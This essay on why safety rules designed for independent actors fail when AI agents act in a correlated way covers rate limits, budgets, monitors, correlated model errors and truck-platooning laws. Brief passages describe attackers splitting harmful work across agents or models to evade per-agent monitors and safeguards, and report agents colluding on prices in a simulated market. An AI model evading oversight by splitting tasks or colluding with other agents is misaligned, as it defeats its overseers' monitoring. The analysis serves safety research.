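# When safety rules made for independent actors meet coordinated AI agents

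## Four kinds of safety rule and what they assume about the actors

Most safety rules apply to one actor at a time: one driver, one account, one computer program. They work well while the actors go about their business separately, and they can fail when the actors move together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, give the example of a company that leaves its purchasing to fifty AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and then act through tools, here by placing orders with suppliers. Each agent has its own spending cap. One day a supplier's prices jump, all fifty agents receive the same alert, and buying at once is the sensible response for every one of them. Every order clears its cap. Together the orders commit the company to more than it can bear, and nobody approved the total. (The company is invented, and the two researchers use it in a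 simulation.)

The spending cap in this story is a per-agent rule, which limits or checks each actor separately without taking the others into account. A ceiling on the whole fleet's orders would be a group-level rule, which applies to the combined behaviour of several actors. Per-agent rules are older and easier to run. They come in several forms, each of which relies on the actors' independence at a different point.

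### The rules

A spacing rule sets how much room a driver leaves to the vehicle directly ahead. Road-safety advice often gives the gap in seconds of travel, which engineers call the time headway. A two-second gap is 50 metres at 90 kilometres an hour and 25 metres at 45. Much of the gap covers the time the driver behind takes to see the brake lights and press the pedal, during which the second vehicle continues at full speed. The rule therefore assumes that the two drivers brake separately, the second always later than the first. If a radio link makes both vehicles brake at nearly the same moment, much of the reason for the gap disappears. Some gap is still needed because one vehicle may have worse brakes or a heavier load than the other.

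A rate limit caps how many actions one account or agent may take in a given time. The common way to enforce it is a token bucket. Suppose the bucket holds at most five tokens and gains one every second, and each request uses one token. When the bucket is empty, a request waits or fails. An agent that has been idle for a while can send five requests at once, and after that one a second. In the ten seconds after an idle spell it can send at most fifteen, using five stored tokens and ten new ones. The bucket allows a short burst but keeps the long-run average to at most one request a second.

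Suppose fifty agents each have a bucket and share a server that can handle a hundred requests a second. In the long run the agents can send no more than fifty requests a second between them, and if their bursts come at different times, the server has room to spare. But if all the buckets are full and one event triggers every agent, 250 requests arrive at once, even though no agent has exceeded its limit. The buckets work as intended, but whoever decided that a hundred requests a second was enough relied on the agents acting independently.

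Whether a rule applies to an individual or a group depends on who counts as the actor. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and *Rate limits*, a page of its documentation, describes a token bucket and a monthly spending cap for each customer organisation. One customer's fifty agents therefore share one allowance, which makes this a group-level rule for that customer. The customer can also set lower limits for separate workspaces, and the organisation's limit still applies if the workspace limits add up to more. Another limit restricts how fast a customer's usage can grow, so a sudden burst can fail even below the ordinary limit. These limits don't apply across customers, so if the agents of a thousand companies respond to the same event, each company has its own allowance. The spending cap also counts only what the customer pays to use the models, so fifty agents could buy a warehouse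 full of parts while using little of it.

A per-agent monitor is a program or a person that judges one agent's actions from that agent's record alone, typically the commands it ran and the messages it sent. The designer assumes that harm will leave enough of a trace to detect in at least one record. That is reasonable when a single agent does the whole job, but when several agents each do a part that looks harmless, every record can pass. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, Anderson (2026) writes that all monitoring protocols known to the author judge agents by their individual records, and real attackers have already split up harmful work to get past such checks.

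A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity once some measured quantity crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices move too far too fast, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions them among the existing restrictions on automated systems that could inspire rules for AI agents. Unlike the other rules in this group, a circuit breaker responds to a collective outcome. A market price reflects what everyone in the market did, so the breaker can trip even if nobody has noticed that the traders were acting together.

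A circuit breaker's reliance on independent actors is harder to see. Whoever sets the threshold presumably looks at past price movements, which reflect whatever variety of opinion past traders had. They must also expect the pause to help, for instance by giving traders time to think again and bringing some back as buyers. If most of the selling comes from programs that react alike, prices may reach the threshold sooner and more often than the old record suggests, and the same programs may simply go on selling when the market reopens. A breaker can also act too late. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried one on their fleet of purchasing agents, and it registered losses only after the agents had placed orders that no one could fully take back.

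### Coordination without a plan

For judging a safety rule, "coordination" has to cover any link between agents' actions, weak or strong, and not only the agreements the word usually suggests. This is because 250 requests arriving at once put the same load on a server whether or not the senders arranged it.

The weakest is a shared trigger, an event or instruction that many agents respond to in the same way. The price alert is an example. The agents need not communicate or even know that the others exist. The more alike they are, the more uniformly they respond, and agents that run on the same model can be very alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a trial in which thirty agents on the same model came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The duplicate names were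 harmless, but another trial shows how the same habit can do damage. Agents had to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, and when they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

Similar agents can also share a blind spot. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, calls this monoculture collapse. It gives the example of a bank-fraud system that relies on five specialised agents for redundancy, all variants of one base model. When fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misreads, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. It is uncertain how common such failures will be. Anthropic expects agents in real use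 to vary more than those in its trials, because they will have different histories and run on different models, but still expects them to behave far more alike than people would in the same situation.

A second kind of tie is convergence through learning. Agents adjust to one another's observed behaviour, in training or during a single run, until they settle into a pattern that none of them proposed. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, all with the same wholesale costs and each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents had no direct channel between them, but they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. The market was small and artificial, and its sellers were all of the same make, so the result is evidence that such convergence can happen but not much of a guide to how often it will.

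Agents can also coordinate by communicating. In another version of the game, the agents had a private channel, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents that communicate can also converge by accident. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias, in which one agent confidently states something false, the next repeats it, and the group reaches a firm consensus that no member had good grounds for. This differs from the blind spot in the fraud example, where the agents would have failed in the same way without communicating.

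The strongest tie is common control, where one person, company or program directs the agents. An attacker who divides a job among agents has this kind of control. Nominal control may have little effect. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game, it made one agent the chief executive in some runs and told the rest to take assignments from it, but the results barely changed. The purchasing fleet is a mixed case. One company owns all fifty agents and could in principle direct them, but the alert made them act together, and the company did not control their total purchases.

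A shared trigger or learned convergence can produce a joint result that no agent aims at or has any representation of. A safeguard that looks for messages, agreements or a ringleader will therefore miss these cases, even though the combined effect on a budget or a server can be as large as that of a plot.

### Two ways to misfire

When actors coordinate, a rule made for independent actors can fail in two ways. It can permit harmful behaviour (a false negative), as when fifty orders are each within their own cap but together overcommit the company. It can also block harmless behaviour (a false positive). For example, trucks with electronically linked brakes can in principle stop safely from a shorter gap than human drivers need, so a law that holds them to the human gap would forbid a safe following distance.

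Discussions of AI agents understandably focus on false negatives rather than false positives, but the obvious fix for one tends to produce the other. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, gives an example in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each checks only its own spending. Each may validly spend 6, and together they spend 12. More careful checking by either agent would not help, because neither can see the total. Splitting the budget beforehand, say 5 to each, makes overspending impossible, but then neither agent can use what the other leaves unspent. An agent that needs 6 when the other needs nothing is refused, even though 6 is within the shared budget.

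The other remedy in *Global Coherence* is a single ledger that checks the total before any spending takes effect. This avoids the needless refusal, but somebody has to own the ledger and every agent has to go through it.

### Safe members, unsafe group

The general claim behind the false negatives is that a group of safe members is not necessarily safe. Hammond and colleagues, several dozen researchers brought together by the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued this at length for AI in February 2025. In their simplest case, someone combines models that evaluators have individually judged safe to get around the safeguards of each, for example by dividing a cyberattack into steps and giving each step to a different model. They objected that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon be interacting with one another. A few months later, Reid and colleagues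 wrote that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They were describing the favourable situation in which one organisation configures and deploys every agent. Their follow-up for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers interactions between agents from different companies, where a failure can arise between two organisations and lie beyond the controls of both.

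Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) make much the same point in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*. They write that alignment of the parts does not guarantee alignment of the whole, where alignment is roughly the fit between what a system does and what its makers want. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments of its own.

Two papers also prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers capabilities that require two others at once. Suppose a forbidden capability C requires both A and B. If one agent has only A and another has only B, neither can reach C alone, but together they can. If C required only one other capability, any agent that had it could reach C alone, and testing agents individually would catch the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a group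 has it whenever each member has it alone. It then constructs pairs of agents in which neither member alone calls a dangerous program on any input, but the pair does.

These counterexamples disprove a guarantee, but they don't show how often real groups go wrong. Some properties may still carry over, either fully or with a known loss. Hammond and colleagues note that, under one standard mathematical definition of privacy, researchers understand well how privacy losses add up when several systems handle the same people's data. They also acknowledge that a group of agents can be more robust than a single agent if its designers use the additional agents to tolerate faults.

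Spending caps can also work when agents coordinate. Two agents capped at 5 each cannot overspend a budget of 10, however closely they coordinate. The company with the purchasing fleet could have had the same assurance by setting fifty caps that added up to what it could afford, but it would then have turned away useful orders on every ordinary day. A company that sets higher caps is relying on its agents not to all spend at once.

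## How correlation changes the arithmetic of a limit

How safely a company can rely on a limit depends on the correlation between its agents' actions, written ρ, which is 0 when the actions are unrelated and 1 when they vary together exactly. In a large fleet, a correlation too weak to notice between two agents can push the total past a limit that looked generous.

### The spread of a total

Suppose N agents draw on one resource, such as a server or a budget. Each agent's demand varies from hour to hour around an average. Its standard deviation, σ, is roughly the typical distance from that average, and its variance is σ².

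In any given hour, the total differs from its own average by the sum of the agents' deviations. The variance of the total is the average of that sum squared. Multiplying out the square gives N terms in which one agent's deviation multiplies itself, and each of these averages σ². It also gives N(N−1) terms that multiply the deviations of two different agents, and each of these averages ρσ², by the definition of correlation. So:

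variance of the total = σ²(N + N(N−1)ρ)

When the agents are independent, the cross terms average zero, because one agent's high demand is as likely to coincide with another's low demand as with a high one. The variance of the total is then Nσ². But a thousand agents have 999,000 cross terms and only 1,000 squared terms, so a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance.

Suppose each of the thousand agents has an average demand of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The total demand then averages 1,000, regardless of how correlated the agents are. An engineer who wants a comfortable margin might build for three standard deviations above that average.

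| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the total | Capacity at three standard deviations | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,095 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 1,314 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 318 | 1,953 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 |

An engineer who assumes independence builds for 1,095 units and, if the total follows a bell curve, expects an overload about one hour in 740. If the correlation is actually 0.1, the spare 95 units are only 0.3 of a standard deviation, and demand exceeds capacity 38% of the time. With a correlation of just 0.01, demand still exceeds capacity 18% of the time. Inspecting the agents one by one won't reveal the problem, because the correlation doesn't change any single agent's average or spread.

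### The effective number of independent agents

The last column of the table comes from asking how many unrelated agents would vary as much, on average, as the correlated fleet does. The average demand of N correlated agents has variance σ²(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N. The average of n unrelated agents has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, where polling a hundred people from one street gives less information than polling a hundred people from all over the country. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965, and applies it to teams of AI agents.

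A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.1 count as about ten independent agents. For example, the thousand could be ten unrelated programs, each running as a hundred identical copies. Most pairs of agents would then be unrelated and the rest identical, so the average correlation would be just under 0.1.

Adding agents barely helps, because the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ as N grows. A million agents with a correlation of 0.1 still count as about ten. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise notes that when agents vote on an answer, the variance of the average vote never shrinks to zero if their correctness stays positively correlated.

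This removes much of the economy of scale that makes shared capacity attractive. At three standard deviations, a thousand independent agents need about 9.5% spare capacity, and a hundred thousand need less than 1%. With a correlation of 0.1, the requirement never falls below about 95%, however many agents there are. This is hard to detect in a small trial, because ten agents need a capacity of about 19 if they are independent and 23 if their correlation is 0.1. An operator could easily mistake that difference for noise and scale up.

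### Checks that miss the same faults

Correlation also weakens redundancy. Suppose two reviewers examine the same work and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. For the general case, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. With miss rates p₁ and p₂:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

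If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of problems. That is the 1% expected if they were independent, plus half of 9% (10% × 90%). The second reviewer catches 90% of what the first misses if they are independent, 45% at a correlation of 0.5, and none at a correlation of 1.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose one fault in ten is obscure, and each of two reviewers independently misses 55% of the obscure faults and 5% of the others. Each reviewer misses 10% of all faults, but both miss 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation is 0.25, and it comes entirely from differences in how hard the faults are to see.

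### Programs written apart

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, a method in which several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

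Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not weed out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a trusted reference version.

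Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

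Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, since each of them involved programs from both universities. Some of the mistakes were natural. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those two cases.

Supporters of the method objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had never tested independence in their own experiments. They added that a NASA-led study of twenty programs had also found dependent failures, even though it used a process much like the one the critics recommended. They conceded that their result covered one small problem and might not extend to others.

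Redundancy helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. With the same individual failure rates and no correlation, the vote would have failed on about one. For the most critical systems, testing can't measure this shortfall. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems require.

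Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent system or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

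Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but those averages overstate the benefit. One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for over half of the original average, and any two sound programs would outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the programs in the group make.

### Shared errors among language models

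Many developers now use one language model to check another, or have a panel of models vote, so researchers have measured how much the models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

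Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses to a prompt and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

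A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. On the pairs of responses that Hossain and colleagues used to compare panels, the three leading models counted as only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 93% of the time. The ten small judges counted as nearly four, but their majority vote was right 60% of the time. The formula measures how much the members add to one another, so a panel can score well even when every member is poor.

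In some cases the additional members add almost nothing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The right answer was the one most of a hundred human annotators had chosen. The nine models counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By the same measure, human annotators counted as 5.8 independent judges.

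Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing reviewers from different model families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. They tested fifteen open models by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

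Under the two-reviewer formula, if each reviewer misses 10% and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the share that both miss falls from 5.5% to 4.6%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate but keeping the correlation at 0.5 lowers that share to 2.6%. A more accurate reviewer can therefore be a better choice than one whose misses are less correlated with the other reviewer's.

All these studies measure judgments. The correlation between agents' purchases or server requests needs to be measured separately.

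### What a single correlation leaves out

The variance formula is exact, but it needs a value for ρ, and past records may give the wrong one. A fleet's purchases can look unrelated for months until a price alert reaches every agent on the same morning. Trading programs that react alike pose the same problem when correlation is measured in a calm market. Limits exist mainly for bad days, and an estimate of ρ from ordinary days can be far too low for those conditions.

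Knowing the correct correlation isn't enough to determine how often extremes occur. Suppose each of the thousand agents needs either nothing or two units, with equal probability, which again gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a model in which agents all share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. With ρ at 0.1, total demand has a standard deviation of 318, as in the table. But the agents all share one outcome 10% of the time, and in half of those cases they all need two units. Demand is then 2,000, which exceeds the three-standard-deviation capacity of 1,953. This happens 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if demand followed a bell curve.

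Redundant checks have the same problem once there are more than two. If a third reviewer joins the earlier pair, also with a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others, all three could miss anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of faults. The pairwise correlations are the same across that range, but at the low end the third reviewer catches most of the faults that the other two both miss, and at the high end it catches none of them.

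Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, and offers evidence that this matters in practice. All 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen cases are not many, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But group failures also exceeded the prediction on programming problems, where tests run the code. Counting the cases in which every member failed gives a better estimate of group failure, although it takes a long record if such cases are rare.

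Correlation can also be negative, which makes a group safer than it would be if its members acted independently. If exactly half of the thousand agents take two units in one hour and the other half take two in the next, the total is 1,000 units every hour and no spare capacity is needed. If the half that goes first is chosen at random, the correlation between any two agents is only about −0.001. The average correlation can't be much lower, because the variance of the total would then be negative. Two reviewers can likewise divide the work so that each catches whatever the other misses. A rule that treats every sign of coordination as a danger would forbid both arrangements.

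Agents don't reliably learn to take turns on their own, however. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had language-model agents repeatedly and independently decide whether to request a unit from a system with fixed capacity. The agents fell into groups with distinct habits and often managed the capacity worse than they would have by flipping coins. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports a similar experiment with seven small models, in which overload fell to nearly zero only when there was enough capacity for the opposing groups that had formed.

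## Following-distance rules and trucks that brake together

Coordination can overload a shared budget, such as a server's capacity, because correlation makes large sums more common, but it can also make close following safer. A vehicle hits the one ahead when its stopping distance is longer by more than the gap between them. If the two stopping distances each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1−ρ), which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1.

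A platoon is a group of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speed and braking by radio. How close they can safely drive depends on what the gap is for.

### What the gap protects against

Suppose two trucks are travelling at speed v when the one in front brakes as hard as it can, losing a_leader metres per second of speed every second. It covers v²/(2·a_leader) metres before it stops. The truck behind continues at full speed for t seconds, which takes it v·t metres, and then brakes at its own rate, a_follower, over a further v²/(2·a_follower). It stops short of the leader if the original gap was at least as long as the difference:

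gap ≥ v·t + (v²/2)(1/a_follower − 1/a_leader)

The first term covers the delay and the second covers the mismatch in brakes. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), with a leader that can brake at 6 metres per second squared and a follower that can brake at 5, the mismatch accounts for 10.4 metres. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 37.5 metres before braking, so the safe gap is about 48 metres. If a radio link cuts the delay to 0.1 seconds, the delay accounts for only 2.5 metres and the safe gap is about 13 metres.

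Here t is the delay between the leader starting to slow and the follower starting to slow. It can be much shorter than the time a truck takes to respond to a command. Truck brakes use air pressure, which takes a moment to build up, but if this takes equally long in both trucks, it adds nothing to t. Heavy Duty Trucking's 2016 article *Michigan Law Opens a Door for Platooning* gives a figure of 10 milliseconds for a linked truck's response to its leader's braking. At 25 metres per second, a truck travels 25 centimetres in that time.

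The link does not reduce the distance needed to allow for the braking mismatch, which is about a fifth of the human driver's gap and four-fifths of the linked truck's. If worn brakes or a heavier load reduce the follower's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the mismatch alone requires 26 metres, twice the linked truck's whole gap in the first example. This distance also grows with the square of the speed, while the distance lost to delay grows only in proportion to speed. A rule for platoons therefore has to account for differences in braking that a rule for human drivers can largely ignore.

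An operator can turn the mismatch to advantage by putting the truck with the weakest brakes in front, which makes the second term negative. (Taken literally, the formula can then give a gap below zero, because it compares only where the trucks come to rest. With a short delay and better brakes behind, the trucks are closest while both are still moving, and they need a little room for that.)

### What American law requires

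In the United States, each state sets its own following-distance rules. *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning, 2019 Edition*, a guide for legislators from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sorts these rules into four kinds. The most common rule for cars requires drivers to follow no more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Alaska and Utah require a gap of two seconds. The other two kinds, which apply mostly to heavy trucks and convoys, either set a fixed distance or require enough room for an overtaking vehicle to move in.

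Arkansas sets a following distance of 200 feet (61 metres) for heavy trucks, and Alabama, California and Delaware set 300 feet (91 metres), according to the same guide. Simon Law PC's *Platooning Legislation 50 State Survey* (2019) lists 250 feet for Kentucky and 300 for Iowa. Michigan's distance is 500 feet (152 metres).

These distances are much longer than a truck driver needs to stop behind another truck. At 25 metres per second, 300 feet takes 3.7 seconds to cover and 500 feet takes six. Alabama's law, as published by the legal information site FindLaw, requires trucks to leave 300 feet so that overtaking vehicles can pull in safely, and linking the trucks' brakes doesn't remove that need. The same section sets a much shorter gap for vehicles in general, 20 feet for every 10 miles an hour, which is 1.4 seconds at any speed.

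A 300-foot rule makes any useful platoon illegal without an exemption. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted 20 US jurisdictions that had exempted commercial platoons from their following-distance rules by mid-2019. California was not among them, and allowed platoons only in a test programme run by its transport department. The institute wants such exemptions everywhere, with few conditions. Existing exemptions vary in how much of the old rule they remove.

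Michigan's code, as of August 2025, exempts platoons from a fixed following distance but still requires them, like everyone else, to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance. The Michigan Legislature's *Distance between vehicles; violation as civil infraction* forbids vehicles over 5,000 pounds to travel within 500 feet of each other outside cities and villages, but exempts any vehicle in a platoon. A companion section, the Michigan Legislature's *Leaving space between trucks or truck tractors; passing; exclusion for platoon*, exempts platoons from leaving room for overtaking vehicles, but they must still let other vehicles reach exits and join the road.

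Utah took a similar course. The Utah Legislature's *Following another vehicle* (2018), which took effect in May 2018, exempts vehicles behind the leader of a "connected platooning system" from the two-second minimum, but not from the "reasonable and prudent" duty. The lead vehicle must still stay two seconds behind whatever is in front of it, which makes sense because the two have no radio link. The bill that made the change, the Utah Legislature's *Vehicle Platooning Amendments* (2018), replaced an exemption that covered only approved test programmes outside urban areas.

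Alabama goes further. As of December 2024, its code exempted the trailing trucks in a platoon from the whole section on following distance, including the "reasonable and prudent" duty, if the platoon "is engaged in electronic brake coordination" and meets any rules that the state's transport department adds. On a plain reading, the exemption ends when the brake coordination does, so if the link drops, a truck 15 metres behind another is immediately 76 metres closer than the law allows.

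Pennsylvania also exempts every vehicle except the leader from its whole section on following too closely. That section, in Justia's *Following too closely* (2023), requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" distance and trucks to leave room for overtakers. In return, the state imposes conditions on the platoon as a group. Under the law as of January 2025, given in FindLaw's *Platooning*, a platoon may have at most three vehicles and must normally stay on motorway-type roads, and each vehicle must carry a visible marker. The operator must file a plan with the state, and the plan counts as approved if the state does not respond within 30 days. Every vehicle needs a driver, except that one follower may drive itself.

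The state's transport department, PennDOT, sets further conditions on its policy page, *Platooning*. Platoons may not run on snow or ice or in poor visibility, and tankers and trucks carrying livestock or loose pipes may not join one. Several of these conditions relate to the mismatch term, since ice or a shifting load can make one truck brake much less effectively than another. The operator chooses the gap, subject to any federal requirements, but it must be at least 40 feet on bridges because of the weight of closely spaced trucks. PennDOT lists no active platooning operations.

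Several states include the need for coordination in their definition of a platoon. In Alabama's version, quoted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the trucks travel at distances "closer than would be reasonable and prudent without the electronic coordination". Pennsylvania and Indiana use nearly the same words. Lawmakers in these states have accepted that a gap that is dangerous for two separate trucks can be safe once they are linked.

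None of the following-distance exemptions in Michigan, Utah, Alabama and Pennsylvania replaces the old distance with a shorter minimum or mentions matching the trucks' brakes. In Michigan and Utah, a police officer or a court would have to decide whether 15 metres was reasonable for a linked pair. That depends largely on how different the two trucks' brakes are, which nobody can judge from the roadside.

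### Disturbances that grow along the line

Two vehicles can satisfy the stopping condition and still disrupt the vehicles behind them. If a truck slows slightly more than the one ahead, it passes on a larger disturbance than it received, and the next truck may do the same. A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes back along it.

Ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control can fail this test. The system uses a car's own sensors to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead, with no radio contact between the two. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour as it followed a lead car through planned changes of speed, then calculated whether a line of such cars would amplify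 a disturbance. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

The researchers then put seven cars of one model in a line behind a lead car, all travelling at 50 miles an hour with the cruise control at its shortest setting. The lead car slowed by 6 miles an hour. Each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 miles an hour, at which point its cruise control reached its minimum working speed and switched off. On average, each car magnified the slowdown by about 23%. At that rate, the first follower would have slowed by just over 7 miles an hour, and its driver would probably have found nothing wrong.

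The fitted models still amplified disturbances at the longest gap setting. At 25 metres per second, they keep 49 to 63 metres at this setting, or about two to two and a half seconds. A line of these cars could therefore comply with a two-second rule, or come very close, and still amplify a disturbance, though for most models it grew more slowly than at the shortest setting.

Testing the cars in pairs also understated the effect. The model fitted to the two-car tests predicted that the last car in the line would stay fast enough to keep its cruise control on, but on the road it slowed down too much.

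These cars are now eight years old. Gunter and colleagues also did not compare them with human drivers, who cause stop-and-go waves too and may be worse. A slightly oversensitive car can harm a whole group of vehicles, but the researchers point to an earlier experiment on a ring track in which a single well-designed automated car smoothed out the waves in the traffic around it.

### How short the gaps can be

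A radio link lets a line of vehicles stay stable at shorter gaps, because each vehicle receives data on a change in acceleration ahead before the change affects its following distance. *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2025) works out how much shorter the gaps can be.

In their model, each vehicle aims for a gap of d + h·v, where d is the gap at a standstill, v is the vehicle's own speed and h is the time headway. Its controller combines three responses. It copies a fraction k_a of the acceleration that the vehicle ahead reports by radio, corrects any difference in speed with strength k_v, and corrects any error in the gap with strength k_p. The vehicle carries out each command after a delay. The designer knows only that this delay never exceeds τ₀.

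The controller has to meet two opposing requirements. Because its response arrives late, it must not respond too strongly, or quick disturbances will grow. The sufficient condition that Ma and colleagues use is:

k_v + h·k_p ≤ (1 − k_a²)/(2τ₀)

But it must respond strongly enough to keep slow disturbances from growing:

k_v + h·k_p/2 ≥ (1 − k_a)/h

The left side of the lower condition is always smaller than the left side of the upper one. Both can hold only if (1 − k_a)/h is less than (1 − k_a²)/(2τ₀), and rearranging this gives:

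h > 2τ₀/(1 + k_a)

Without a radio link, k_a is 0 and the headway must exceed 2τ₀. A vehicle can keep a shorter headway if it copies more of the acceleration reported by the vehicle ahead, but k_a must stay below 1. Ma and colleagues prove that copying the acceleration in full amplifies some rapid disturbances.

A vehicle can also use reports from several vehicles ahead. If it uses r of them and gives each acceleration the weight k_a, which must now be below 1/r, the bound becomes:

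h > 4τ₀/((1 + r)(1 + r·k_a))

The vehicle aims to stay one headway behind the nearest vehicle ahead, two behind the next, and so on. Over r vehicles ahead, this averages (1 + r)/2 headways, so each headway can be shorter. With r = 1, the formula reduces to the one for a single vehicle ahead.

The table gives the bounds for a maximum delay of half a second. The gaps include the 5-metre standstill distance that Ma and colleagues use in their example.

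| What the follower uses | Bound on headway | Headway with τ₀ = 0.5 s | Gap at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors | 2τ₀ | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Sensors and the acceleration of the vehicle ahead (k_a = 0.5) | 2τ₀/(1 + k_a) | 0.67 s | 22 m |
| Reports from three vehicles ahead (r = 3, k_a = 0.2) | 4τ₀/((1 + r)(1 + r·k_a)) | 0.31 s | 13 m |

The proofs show that any headway above the bound is enough if the designer chooses k_v and k_p well, but not that every shorter headway fails. In simulations with ten followers, however, headways of 0.9 seconds without radio and 0.6 seconds with it both amplified the disturbance. The first two followers in a platoon need longer headways than the rest because they have fewer than three vehicles ahead of them. Ma and colleagues gave them headways of 0.7 and 0.5 seconds, while the vehicles further back kept 0.32 seconds.

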